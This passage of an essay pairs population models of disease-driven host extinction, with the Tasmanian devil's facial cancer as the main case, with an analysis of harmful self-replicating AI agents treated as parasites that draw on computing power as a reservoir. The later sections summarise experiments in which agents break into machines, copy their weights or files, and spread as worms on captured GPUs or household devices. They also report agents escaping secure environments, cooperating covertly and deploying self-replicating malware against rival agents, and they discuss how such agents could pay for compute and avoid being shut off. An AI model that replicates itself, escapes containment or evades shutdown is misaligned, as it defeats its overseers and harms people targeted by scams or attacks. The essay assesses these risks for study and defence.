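A reservoir can drive a species extinct because it keeps infecting the last survivors at the same rate as before. A parasite with only one host and no reservoir can do the same if infected animals meet uninfected ones at a steady rate as the population shrinks. This is easy to show in a model, but clear cases in nature are much harder to find.

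### Extinction in the single-host model

Suppose that each animal meets a fixed number of others per year, however large the herd is. An infected animal then passes on the parasite at a rate B multiplied by the uninfected share of the herd, and the two groups change as follows:

Change in uninfected hosts per year = b(X + Y) − dX − BXY/(X + Y)

Change in infected hosts per year = BXY/(X + Y) − (d + a)Y

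The only change from the original single-host model is replacing kXY with BXY/(X + Y), which makes transmission frequency-dependent. R0 becomes B/(d + a), which does not depend on herd size.

The fate of the herd depends on the infected share, p. Each infected animal causes B(1 − p) new infections per year, and infected animals die at rate d + a, so the infected group grows at rate B(1 − p) − d − a. The whole herd grows at rate b − d − ap. The share stops changing when these two rates are equal, which happens at:

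p = 1 − b/(B − a)

If B is smaller than a + b, the share falls to zero instead. The herd dies out if deaths from infection exceed the surplus of births over ordinary deaths:

ap > b − d

If the same animal as before has a birth rate of 0.5, an ordinary death rate of 0.3 and an extra death rate of 1.5, and B is 3, the infected share settles at 1 − 0.5/1.5, or two thirds. Infection then kills animals at a rate of 1.0 per year across the herd, while births exceed ordinary deaths by only 0.2. The herd therefore shrinks at a rate of 0.8 per year, losing about 55 per cent of its members each year. From that point, a herd of 1,000 would be down to one animal in about nine years. The parasite also declines, since each infected animal now infects only about 0.6 others, but no faster than the herd.

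R0 in this example is only 1.7. With density-dependent transmission, the parasite had an R0 of ten in a herd of 1,000, and the herd still settled at 115.

With these birth and death rates, the herd dies out if B is above about 2.08, and the parasite cannot maintain its share of the herd if B is below 2. Almost any parasite of this kind that could persist in the herd would therefore destroy it. When B is about 2.08, the force of infection is about 0.28 per year, the same as the limit for a reservoir. The two limits match because whether a small herd survives depends on how often its members catch the infection, not on whether they catch it from each other or from outside.

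### Which contacts stay constant

Sexually transmitted and insect-borne diseases are the usual examples of frequency-dependent transmission. *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation* (Boldin and Kisdi, 2016) also includes diseases of herd animals. These animals stay close together, so a herd half the size occupies about half the area and each member has as many neighbours as before. Social groups of a fixed size, such as school classes, have a similar effect.

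Experiments only partly support these examples. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* (Ferrari, Perkins and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which researchers varied both the density of white campion plants and the share infected with a fungus that pollinating insects carry. The insects deposited more of the fungus where a larger share of the plants had it, and density made no difference. But in an experiment on ladybirds with a sexually transmitted mite, infection rose with density because crowded ladybirds mated with more partners. Knowing how a disease spreads is therefore not enough to tell which model applies.

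Measles has about the same R0 in small and large populations, as frequency dependence implies, but within any one population it behaves more like a density-dependent disease. Ferrari and colleagues explained this by simulating epidemics in networks of 100 to 10,000 individuals, each of whom could infect only their own contacts. The infection reached the best-connected individuals first, and once they were gone, the rest had fewer contacts who could infect them. A disease can therefore look frequency-dependent when researchers compare populations of different sizes, yet still slow down as it depletes any one of them, so such comparisons alone are not a good basis for inferring a risk of extinction.

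Many diseases probably spread in both ways, such as through chance encounters and mating. Ryder, Miller and colleagues (2007) found in *Host-parasite population dynamics under combined frequency- and density-dependent transmission* that even a small amount of density-independent transmission makes extinction possible. In the worked example, with a herd of 1,000 and k at 0.018, one infected animal would at first infect about 18 others a year through chance encounters. If it also infected slightly more than two a year through mating, the herd would die out, because infections from mating would continue after chance encounters became rare.

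The contact rate cannot stay constant down to the last few animals, since even animals looking for mates eventually fail to find them. Boldin and Kisdi accept this, but point out that by then the population may be so small that it dies out by chance.

A wombat population in central Tasmania fell by 80 per cent over seven years during an outbreak of mange, a skin disease caused by mites, and the decline did not slow. *Density independent decline from an environmentally transmitted parasite* (Carver, Lewin and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 27 per cent of the animals had visible mange on average, and that this share rose slightly as wombats became scarcer. However, wombats catch these mites from their surroundings, so this case has as much in common with the frogs and bats as with a disease that spreads through mating.

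### The Tasmanian devil's contagious cancer

The best test of frequency-dependent extinction is the Tasmanian devil, a meat-eating marsupial whose natural range is now limited to Tasmania. Devil facial tumour disease is a cancer whose living cells pass between devils when they bite each other. People first noticed it in 1996, after biologists had trapped more than 2,000 devils over three decades without seeing a case. It kills nearly every devil that catches it and has no other known host.

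Devils bite each other most during the mating season, when males guard females, and they do this whether devils are common or rare. Ferrari and colleagues noted that the share of devils infected also stayed high in populations that had already declined severely, as frequency dependence implies. In 2006, the ecologists Hamish McCallum and Menna Jones warned in *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness* that if transmission worked this way, no threshold would protect the species. Later models of frequency-dependent transmission predicted that the devil could die out, and in 2008 the Red List classified it as endangered.

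Tasmanian devils have declined severely but have not gone extinct. *Quantifying 25 years of disease-caused declines in Tasmanian devil populations* (Cunningham, Comte and colleagues, 2021) used 35 years of night-time roadside counts and trapping records from 15 sites to estimate that the population fell from 53,000 in 1996 to 16,900 in 2020, and that the disease reduced local densities by 82 per cent. Yet devils survived at every site where the disease had been present for a long time. On the Freycinet Peninsula, where it arrived in 2001, researchers were still trapping devils in 2021 for *Life-history trade-offs and reproductive strategies in Tasmanian devils following disease-induced population decline*. In the simple frequency-dependent model, the herd would have kept shrinking at the same rate until no animals were left.

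Australian Geographic (2026) put the devil population at about 15,000 in January 2026 and reported a forecast that it will level off at about 12,000 around 2030. Jones told the magazine that the remaining decline is due to the disease's recent arrival on the west coast, where devils have had no time to evolve resistance, and that she expects those populations to recover. The forecast comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who left evolution out of their model and so in effect assumed that newly infected populations will follow the same course as those infected earlier.

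### Why the devils have survived

Simulations now also suggest that devils will probably survive, but they are weaker evidence than the field record. Wells, Hamede and colleagues (2019), in *Individual and temporal variation in pathogen load predicts long-term impacts*, simulated a million versions of a devil population with different assumptions and kept the 122 that best matched ten years of data from one site in western Tasmania. Over 100 simulated years, devils died out in 21 per cent of those versions, the disease died out in 57 per cent, and both survived in 22 per cent.

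However, the model assumes some of the disputed protection. In its equations, a devil's risk of infection is a sum over the infected devils near it, so the risk falls as infected devils become scarce. *Disruption of Metapopulation Structure Reduces Tasmanian Devil Facial Tumour Disease Spread* (2021) describes another simulation with density-dependent transmission and acknowledges a mismatch with the field data. In both simulations, the disease becomes less common soon after devils begin to decline, but in the wild the infected share stays high. The paper suggests that both kinds of transmission probably operate. Ryder and colleagues' result implies that such a mixture would leave extinction possible in principle.

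Several features of the disease and the devils could explain why the frequency-dependent models were too pessimistic. Storfer, Beer and colleagues (2025), in *The devil in more detail*, emphasise that the cancer develops slowly. Infected females often live long enough to breed in the next mating season, and they do not pass the disease to their young. McCallum and Jones had already reported a threefold increase in females breeding in their first year. Extra births could make a large difference. In the worked example, the herd would stop shrinking if its birth rate rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

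Devils also seem to have fewer infectious contacts than the model assumes. Sick devils interact less with others as their tumours grow, and after a population declines, females use smaller areas that overlap less. Cunningham and colleagues found that the disease spread across the island faster where devils were more numerous. So transmission within a population may be frequency-dependent, while spread between populations depends on density. Slower spread delayed the disease's arrival in some populations, but it does not explain why devils survived in places where the disease had been present for decades.

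There is good genetic evidence that devils have been evolving in response to the disease. Storfer and colleagues cite a study that found signs of recent selection at 186 places in the devil genome, many of them near genes already linked to the disease. Tumours have shrunk without treatment in some wild devils. In a study of how quickly devils became infected, particular combinations of devil and tumour genes explained about 32 per cent of the variation, compared with 12 per cent for devil genes alone and 8 per cent for tumour genes alone. This suggests that the devils and the cancer are adapting to each other.

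It is less certain that evolution saved any population. Cunningham and colleagues cautioned in 2021 that nobody knew how the genetic changes affected the disease, or whether they had helped populations persist. Storfer and colleagues are more confident, and cite a newer simulation in which devils and tumours both evolve. But adding evolution did not improve the devils' chances of survival. They survived in 77 per cent of the newer runs, compared with 79 per cent in the earlier simulation by Wells and colleagues. Storfer and colleagues give the earlier figure as 57 per cent, which counts only the runs in which the disease disappeared. Adding evolution did make it more likely that devils and the disease would both persist, which happened in 50 per cent of runs instead of 22 per cent.

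Storfer and colleagues also cite genetic estimates that, in two lineages of the tumour, the number of new infections per infected devil fell from about 3.5 to about one. Critics showed that this work had overestimated the tumour's mutation rate. Storfer and colleagues accept the error, but report that a reanalysis gives the same decline. Even if the estimate is right, the decline is only weak evidence that the tumour has become less infectious, because the number falls in any epidemic as uninfected animals become scarce, and it equals one whenever an infection is steady. A value near one is still encouraging, because in the worked example the number drops to about 0.6 when the herd is heading for extinction.

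In 2014, researchers discovered a second contagious cancer among devils in southern Tasmania. It is unrelated to the first and also fatal. In the laboratory, its cells grow twice as fast as those of the older cancer and displace them when the two grow together. But the University of Tasmania's *Tasmanian devils showing signs of coexistence with second cancer* reported in July 2026 that more than a decade of monitoring had shown the cancer spreading more slowly than expected and the affected populations remaining stable.

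These results support a reassuring observation by McCallum and Jones, who in 2006 knew of no single-host pathogen that had destroyed its host. The devil seemed likely to become the first host lost this way, but 20 years later it survives. *Infection-induced host extinction* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2025) still lists frequency-dependent transmission among the theoretical mechanisms of extinction. But there is little evidence that any disease has exterminated a species. Ferrari and colleagues note that De Castro and Bolker reviewed 43 field papers and found direct evidence of it in only one. The absence of known cases is also weaker evidence than it appears, because a single-host pathogen that destroyed its host would have vanished too. It is still the best evidence for Boudry's rule, but it covers only parasites with no other host.

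### When hosts evolve fast enough

In evolutionary rescue, a population heading for extinction recovers because it adapts. In *Drivers of the likelihood of evolutionary rescue*, published in October 2026, Laurinne Balstad and Marissa Baskett used simulations to find out when populations facing a new disease can recover this way. Each simulated animal carried a gene that could protect it in one of three ways: preventing infection, preventing death from infection, or speeding up recovery. This protection could also reduce the number of young an animal had. Balstad and Baskett ran each combination of conditions 2,500 times.

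Rescue was most likely in large populations, which produce more useful mutations and are less likely to lose them by chance. The gene had to give strong protection while reducing fitness only slightly or moderately. Genes that prevented death rescued populations more often than genes that prevented infection. Extinction was least likely when animals could recover and become immune. It was more likely when the disease went through many rounds of infection between breeding seasons, although the populations that did adapt did so faster.

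When the disease spread only within the population, and in a density-dependent way, it often died out before the hosts had adapted. When a reservoir kept reintroducing the disease, the population could not recover through the disease dying out, and extinction was generally more common. Rescue through adaptation was also more common, because constant exposure kept favouring resistant animals. Without a reservoir, a protective gene that otherwise reduced fitness could slightly increase the risk of extinction, because animals that survived infection kept the disease going and numbers stayed low for longer.

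Shielding some animals from infection helped in these simulations, even though one might expect it to slow the evolution of resistance. The unexposed animals kept the population going while resistance spread among the rest. Rescue was less likely in simulations where the threat struck every unprotected animal at once and permanently. This is a reason to preserve refuges, such as the high mountains where Hawaiian birds escape malaria, even if they cover only a small part of a species' range.

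The results apply only loosely to devils. Balstad and Baskett did not simulate frequency-dependent transmission or allow the pathogen to evolve. They modelled a single gene with a large effect, whereas resistance in devils seems to involve many genes, and other theoretical work suggests that this makes rescue less likely. In their simulations, rescue meant recovery to at least 95 per cent of the numbers the habitat can support. They list the devil among species that show disease-driven adaptation, but it does not meet that standard. Its population is below a third of its 1996 size, and Storfer and colleagues think a full recovery is unlikely. Some species, such as bighorn sheep and black-footed ferrets, have fared worse than devils, losing whole local populations to disease.

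### Whether parasites grow milder

Boudry's second precedent was that viruses often become less lethal over time. Natural selection sometimes has this effect, but it favours the strain that causes the most new infections, whatever that does to the host. In the single-host model, an infected animal causes B(1 − p)/(d + a) new infections on average before it dies. If deadlier strains spread no faster than mild ones, B is the same for all strains, and a mild strain does better because its hosts live longer. But if deadlier strains spread faster, the most successful strain may be fairly deadly.

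Myxomatosis is the classic example. The myxoma virus comes from South American rabbits, in which it causes little more than a lump in the skin. Australian scientists released it in 1950 to control European rabbits, and it killed more than 99 per cent of those it infected. Within a few years, somewhat milder strains had largely replaced the original. The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues worked out why by testing virus samples on laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved resistance. Mosquitoes pick up the virus from sores on a sick rabbit's skin. The original strain killed rabbits so quickly that mosquitoes had little time to pick it up, while the mildest strains produced sores that contained less virus and healed sooner. Strains between these extremes therefore spread best.

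The virus became milder, but the strains that took over still killed most of the laboratory rabbits they infected, typically 70 to 95 per cent. Wild rabbits fared better over time largely because they evolved resistance. Their resistance then changed which strains succeeded, since a strain that would quickly kill an ordinary rabbit might leave a resistant one alive and infectious for weeks. Some strains from the 1990s were again extremely lethal to laboratory rabbits. The history of myxomatosis therefore supports the claim that a very deadly virus can evolve towards lower virulence, but not that it will end up mild.

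A parasite can also become much milder and still destroy its host. Suppose that deadlier strains spread faster, but with diminishing returns, so that B equals 5a/(1 + a), where a is the extra death rate. When a is 1.5, B is 3, as before. Selection then favours milder strains until a falls to about 0.48, less than a third of its starting value. B is then about 1.6, and 56 per cent of the herd is infected. The herd now shrinks by about 7 per cent a year instead of 55. That would give it much more time to evolve resistance, but without further change it would still die out. The result depends on the numbers, and with a higher birth rate the herd would survive.

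All of this depends on the parasite losing some transmission when its host dies, which hardly happens when the target catches its infections from a reservoir. If the target never passes the parasite on, a strain that kills every target animal it infects leaves as many descendants as one that does them no harm, provided that both spread equally well in the reservoir. The parasite may become milder in the target as a side effect of some change that helps it in the reservoir, but it could just as easily become more harmful. People almost never pass on rabies, for example, and it has remained nearly always fatal to them for as long as there are records of it.

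A parasite can harm even a single host without reducing its own spread from that host. Boldin and Kisdi considered a parasite that lowers its host's birth rate without shortening the host's life. Fewer births leave fewer animals to infect later, but this loss affects every strain equally. A strain that spreads faster by making its hosts less fertile gets all the benefit of the faster spread and suffers only a small part of the loss. Selection therefore does not act against this kind of harm, even when the harm threatens the population on which every strain depends.

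### Parasites that evolve their hosts to extinction

Evolutionary suicide is evolution that makes a species destroy itself. Boldin and Kisdi showed that a parasite with frequency-dependent transmission can do this in two ways. The more obvious is to become deadlier. In one of their examples, an initially mild parasite evolves to spread faster, and the extra death rate it causes in hosts rises with its transmission rate. Each new strain displaces the last until the extra death rate passes 1.18. The host can then no longer replace its losses, and host and parasite die out together.

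The parasite can also cause extinction by becoming milder. In the worked example, if B stays at 3 but the extra death rate starts at 2.47, infected animals die so quickly that only about 6 per cent of the herd is infected at any time, and the herd still grows by 6 per cent a year. A milder strain, with an extra death rate of 2, would displace the original because its hosts live longer and infect more animals. Half the herd would then be infected, and the herd would shrink at a rate of 0.8 per year. If B stayed the same, the extra death rate would have to fall below about 0.24 before the herd was safe again, and the herd might die out first.

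Boldin and Kisdi find this second route especially worrying for pathogens that have just jumped to a new species, because these are often deadlier than is good for their own transmission. In another of their examples, the outcome depends entirely on how deadly the pathogen is at first. If it starts out mild, it evolves to a moderate extra death rate of 0.84 and the host survives. An extremely deadly pathogen also becomes milder, but once its extra death rate falls past a critical value of 6.25, the host dies out before the pathogen can reach the safe range.

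Other causes of death can make a disease exterminate a species that would otherwise survive it. When Boldin and Kisdi raised the ordinary death rate of the same host from 0.01 to 0.8 in sparse populations, even the mild strains evolved to be deadly enough to exterminate it. If many hosts will die soon anyway, a parasite loses less by killing them and gains more by spreading quickly. This strengthens the case for reducing the number of devils that die on roads, as Cunningham and colleagues recommended. They also warned that breeding devils for resistance might favour more aggressive tumours.

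So far, this kind of evolutionary suicide has been found only in models, and it depends on contact rates staying nearly constant as the population shrinks. Balstad and Baskett did find something similar with density-dependent transmission, when hosts evolved a costly tolerance that kept the disease circulating, but they think the conditions for it are narrow.

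## Computing power as the reservoir of a harmful AI agent

A harmful AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps, does damage, and runs without the permission of anyone responsible for it. It needs computing power, which often comes from people it does not harm. In this respect it is more like the frog fungus than the Tasmanian devil's cancer.

### Three meanings of "host"

When people compare an AI agent to a parasite, "host" can mean the machines it runs on, the AI systems it spreads through, or the people it harms. For example, an agent might run scams from a rented server that stores its files and runs its program, while a language model on another company's computers determines its next action. The victims may have no connection with either company. A virus that infects only rabbits lives in, spreads through and harms the same animals, and Boudry's rule depends on that.

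AI systems can carry a replicator even when nobody takes over a machine. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, mention an earlier experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a hostile prompt, text that changes what a language model does, copied itself from one AI application to another. In a case like this, the owners keep control of their computers while the models running on them pass the text along.

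Some malware does harm the same machines it spreads through. A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days. A worm that disabled every machine it reached would soon have few left to spread from, much like a deadly rabbit virus. But an agent that only uses a machine's processing power doesn't have this problem. The owner may notice only that the device is slow, while the agent harms other people.

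In that situation, the machines are the reservoir and people are the target, and the force of infection could rise as targets become scarcer. Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent each send 10,000 fraudulent messages a day to a population of a million people, so that each person gets ten a day. If half of those people went offline, the rest would each get 20.

### What an agent has to copy

A language model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights fill about a terabyte. Sending that much data over a slow, 10-megabit-per-second home connection would take more than nine days. Some companies also have safeguards to stop anyone from moving their weights elsewhere.

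*Personality Self-Replicators*, an essay from early 2026, describes a much easier route through OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model work as a long-running assistant. A few text files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The same home connection could send them in 0.04 seconds, and anyone can download the rest of the program.

The essay gives a harmless example. A user tells her agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent uses her account with a hosting company to rent a server, installs OpenClaw there, copies its files across and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same personality and apparent goals. The copy would be more worrying if nobody was paying attention to it, or if it was running scams.

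An agent that copies its files but not its model's weights depends on someone continuing to provide a language model, because the files do nothing without one. An agent that copies the weights too needs only a machine powerful enough to run the model. The first kind's reservoir is therefore the market for access to models, while the second kind's is hardware.

The essay predicts that file copying will arrive sooner than weight copying and do less harm, with damage comparable to that of computer viruses. It is more concerned about weight copying, which it associates with models advanced enough to make a takeover a real risk. That association now looks doubtful, because a model too small to be expected to take over can copy itself to another machine. Air and colleagues showed this in May 2026 with a model that had only 27 billion weights and ran on a single chip.

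The distinction also matters less when a model's weights are public. An agent that copies files can switch from a company's model to a freely available one. An agent that copies weights does not always need to transmit them itself. In a minority of the successful runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a public website for AI models, although nobody had suggested this. Such an agent has to transmit little more than an agent that copies only text files does.

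Text files are also easy to alter. An agent changes its own description whenever it adds a line, and the versions that spread fastest become common. According to the essay, this could begin soon after such agents start spreading, and they would be much harder to stop afterwards.

### Who supplies the computing power

In the single-host model, the parasite declines without anyone intervening, whereas the supply of computing power usually falls only when somebody withdraws it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the person who can withdraw it suffers from the harm, or at least hears about it.

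| Source | Who pays | Who can switch it off | Does supply fall as harm rises? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented servers | The agent, or a person backing it | The hosting company | Only if the company notices and acts |
| Paid access to a company's model | The agent, or a person backing it | The company running the model | Yes, for misuse that the company detects |
| Stolen accounts | The account's owner | The owner, the bank or the seller | Yes, once the owner sees the bill |
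| Hijacked machines | The machines' owners | Each owner, one machine at a time | Hardly, if the harm falls on others |
| Open-weight models on private hardware | The hardware's owner | The owner, or a government that finds it | Not if the owner accepts the harm |

An agent that rents its computing power needs a way to pay for it, though *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that some hosting is free and that users sometimes give their agents a credit card number. People have also experimented with agents that bet on prediction markets, do gig work, apply for jobs or issue cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these experiments fail, and according to the essay, it is hard to tell the successes from the hype. But agents can work for much less than people can, so they should be able to compete at any task they do well.

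Where the money comes from determines whether harming people starves the agent. Suppose that a copy costs $100 a month to run and that scams bring in $1 a month for every 1,000 people it can reach. The number of people it needs is then:

(running cost − other income) / scam income per person

With no other income, the copy needs 100,000 people within reach to cover its costs. With fewer, it would go broke, just as a parasite with one host species dies out when the host population falls below a threshold. If the copy also earns $60 a month from legitimate work, it needs only 40,000 people. If it earns $100 a month, it covers its costs without any victims.

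Hosting companies could easily shut down the agent's server, but they would first have to notice the agent. From the outside, it looks like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. A hosting company also has little financial reason to look closely at a customer who pays on time. It loses money only if the payments are fraudulent, or if complaints and legal trouble cost more than the customer brings in.

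Companies that sell access to models are in a better position, because they can inspect the requests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said it had blocked each malicious activity it identified (Associated Press, 2026). This is some evidence that supply falls as harm rises, though it doesn't cover the misuse that Anthropic missed. A banned agent can also move to another provider.

When an agent uses a stolen account, the person who pays is also a victim and has a strong reason to cancel the card. Of these sources, stolen accounts are the closest to the rabbit case. But the feedback works on only one account at a time. An agent that obtains new accounts as fast as it loses old ones can keep running indefinitely, and most of the people it harms will not be the holders of those accounts.

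Owners of hijacked machines have much less reason to act, because they lose only some electricity and speed. The Kimwolf network had more than two million hijacked devices at its peak, mostly cheap television boxes and routers, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻. Police can sometimes act when owners don't, but the effect may not last. *Personality Self-Replicators* gives the example of Emotet, a family of malware. Agencies from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests in 2021, and within a year it was spreading again.

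The hardest source to cut off is an open-weight model on hardware whose owner is willing to run the agent. Anyone can download such a model's weights, and nobody can recall them afterwards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that can carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but they acknowledge that the model can also help people defend their systems. Z.ai released the model about five months after Anthropic announced its own first model with similar abilities, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. Some owners may even welcome the spread.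 *Personality Self-Replicators* mentions a developer who wants to create self-replicating agents and release them.

### Copying in tests

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in April 2025, divides self-copying into obtaining resources, getting model weights out of where they are stored, installing them on new computers, and continuing to run. According to Air and colleagues' summary of the results, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on each of 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

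That standard is lenient, since a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of its tries has about a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. RepliBench also scored each task separately, whereas a real replicator would have to complete all the stages in turn. If it had a 50 per cent chance of completing each of the four stages, independently of the others, it would complete all four in only about 6 per cent of attempts.

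AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes simplified self-replication among its tests of what models can do autonomously. Success rates on tasks such as obtaining computing power and passing identity checks rose from under 5 per cent in 2023 to more than 60 per cent by mid-2025, according to BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*. AISI still judged autonomous replication in the real world unlikely, but it made that judgement before any of the 2026 experiments.

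Early demonstrations of complete self-copying left out the hardest part, gaining access to a new machine. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models, with 70 and 72 billion weights, copied themselves in 50 and 90 per cent of attempts. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?* notes that the copies ran on a separate filesystem and that the research had statistical gaps. Pan and colleagues (2025) reached a success rate of 70 per cent with a smaller model, again by giving it direct access to the target. These results show that models can install and start other models, which is useful to a replicator, but ordinary software can do this too.

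Air and colleagues at Palisade Research in Berkeley added the requirement that an agent break into another machine. It then had to install a complete copy of a model there, with the software that lets it act, and confirm that the copy answered requests. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, did this in 33 per cent of the attempts in which it didn't refuse the task. A larger model from the same family managed 19 per cent, but it refused in 77 of 124 runs.

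Models that run only on their makers' computers had no access to their own weights in this experiment, so they could not copy themselves and installed the larger Qwen model instead. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from 0 to 33 per cent between August 2025 and March 2026. Air and colleagues used these results to estimate what open-weight models might soon do, which is reasonable if open-weight models keep following the leading models as closely as they have so far.

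Replication stops if the copies cannot copy themselves, so Air and colleagues also tested whether they could. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to the United States, and its copies spread to Finland and then India. This took two hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19 per cent at the first step, 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third. With only one try at each step, about one chain in 1,000 would complete all three. A replicator outside a laboratory could try many times, so the low rates would slow it down but wouldn't necessarily stop it.

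These chains depended on a lot of preparation by the researchers, who told the agent to replicate, set up machines with powerful chips, and arranged for each copy to find the next target under the same name. Each target had a single simple flaw and no layers of defence. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* reported that the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly", though he also saw value in the research.

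### A worm that runs on captured hardware

None of those experiments tested whether an agent could find its own computing power for days. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) came closest, with a prototype worm that ran an open-weight model on the machines it captured. The model, published in 2025, fits on one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The worm worked out a separate plan for each machine, whereas ordinary worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so patching a few flaws stops them.

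Guan and colleagues released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. On average the worm gained full control of 23.1 machines, or 70 per cent of the network, and copied itself to 20.4 of them. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. The worm also read published security advisories and used them to exploit three flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended.

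When the worm captured a machine with a GPU, it installed the model there. Copies on weaker machines sent their queries to the machines with GPUs, and if one of those went down, the queries went to another. In biological terms, the machines with GPUs were a reservoir within the network. They sustained the worm as it spread to many machines that could not have maintained it alone.

Guan and colleagues emphasise that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the victims pay for the computing. They conclude that AI companies' refusals and usage limits are irrelevant to such a worm. This seems right for a worm that already has enough GPUs. In the experiment, though, the first copy did its reasoning on GPU machines that were outside the network and stood in for earlier victims. The worm could then move to captured GPUs, but the experiment doesn't show how it would have obtained its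 first GPUs.

Guan and colleagues also helped the worm by instructing it to spread and by building elaborate software to make up for the model's weaknesses, including a memory, ready-made tools and a library of guidance. Every machine on the network had at least one planted flaw and none had active defences, whereas on a real network, well-protected machines would surround the vulnerable ones. However, the researchers deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide or resist removal, so a malicious developer could build something harder to eradicate. The agent sometimes rewrote its own code to get around local security controls, but the outer containment held because it ran at a level the agent could not reach.

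### Cheap devices as a reservoir

In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) concluded that small models might be only months away from copying themselves across household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens, without using any data-centre chips. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, doubling every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central off switch.

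The evidence comes from several separate tests. In one, the researchers bought 15 television boxes for about $55 each and divided a model with 26 billion weights among them themselves. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 500-word page would take about half an hour. In another, a model with nine billion weights had to get a different small model running on unfamiliar hardware, and it succeeded on eight of nine types.

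The test that looked most like a worm took place on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that the only open-weight model to complete every step was GLM-5.2, a larger model from Z.ai. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the other. However, GLM-5.2 was installing a model with eight billion weights, not a copy of itself. Small models could do many of the individual steps but couldn't combine them.

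Nolan reports that Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, dismissed the study on X, objecting that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Zhou and Freeman disclosed these limits. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" and notes that they treat the results as an upper bound. Kurtzer is right that the study doesn't demonstrate a working household worm, but Zhou and Freeman claimed only that one may soon be possible. Their estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 assumes that progress continues at its past rate.

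Such agents might evolve by passing on what they learn. When small models left notes for later copies, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. This is a simple example of the inherited learning that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had warned about, although the notes helped with only one part of the process.

Cheap devices would provide very little computing power. The researchers estimated that a network the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once. Together, the copies would do the work of roughly 40 H100s, a type of data-centre chip. By comparison, Guan and colleagues note that the kinds of GPU they used have shipped in the millions. The reservoir that is hardest to shut off is therefore also one of the weakest, and an agent that needed more computing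 power would have to move to machines that use a lot of electricity and have attentive owners.

Models that fit on a single cheap device are also unreliable. Saxton put one with a billion weights on a small home computer and gave it a list of three devices to control. The model then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that such a model is far from being able to run a worm.

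### Spread outside tests

Nobody appears to have recorded an AI agent that kept copying itself from machine to machine outside a test, but some of the necessary abilities have appeared separately in the real world. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, describe how agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and broke into companies, including Hugging Face in July 2026. These incidents show that agents can break into real systems without anyone intending it, but not that they would then set up lasting copies of themselves.

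There is less evidence about whether agents would try to replicate without instructions. Air and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which more than half of the tested models tried to when they had access to a computer cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a test in which Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting goals for a shared program. The agents attacked one another with self-replicating malware. They were spreading a weapon against rivals, not copies of themselves, but the test suggests that ordinary conflicts over work can lead agents to use self-replication as a tool.

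The lack of recorded cases is good evidence that no large, destructive outbreak has happened, but weaker evidence that no small one has. An agent that pays its bills and does no obvious damage would be easy to overlook, much as ordinary surveys would have missed the infected frogs dying in Chile.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both given autonomous replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic at first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but has since dropped it as a trigger, and OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer affects whether it releases a model.

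### Where the comparison with a pond fails

The obvious objection to treating computing power as a reservoir is that people own it. Every server has an owner who can turn it off, most owners measure what their customers use, and many know who is paying. Biologists have no comparable control over the water where the fungal frog disease chytridiomycosis spreads. If they could find every infected pond and drain it overnight without harming anything else, the disease would be far less dangerous.

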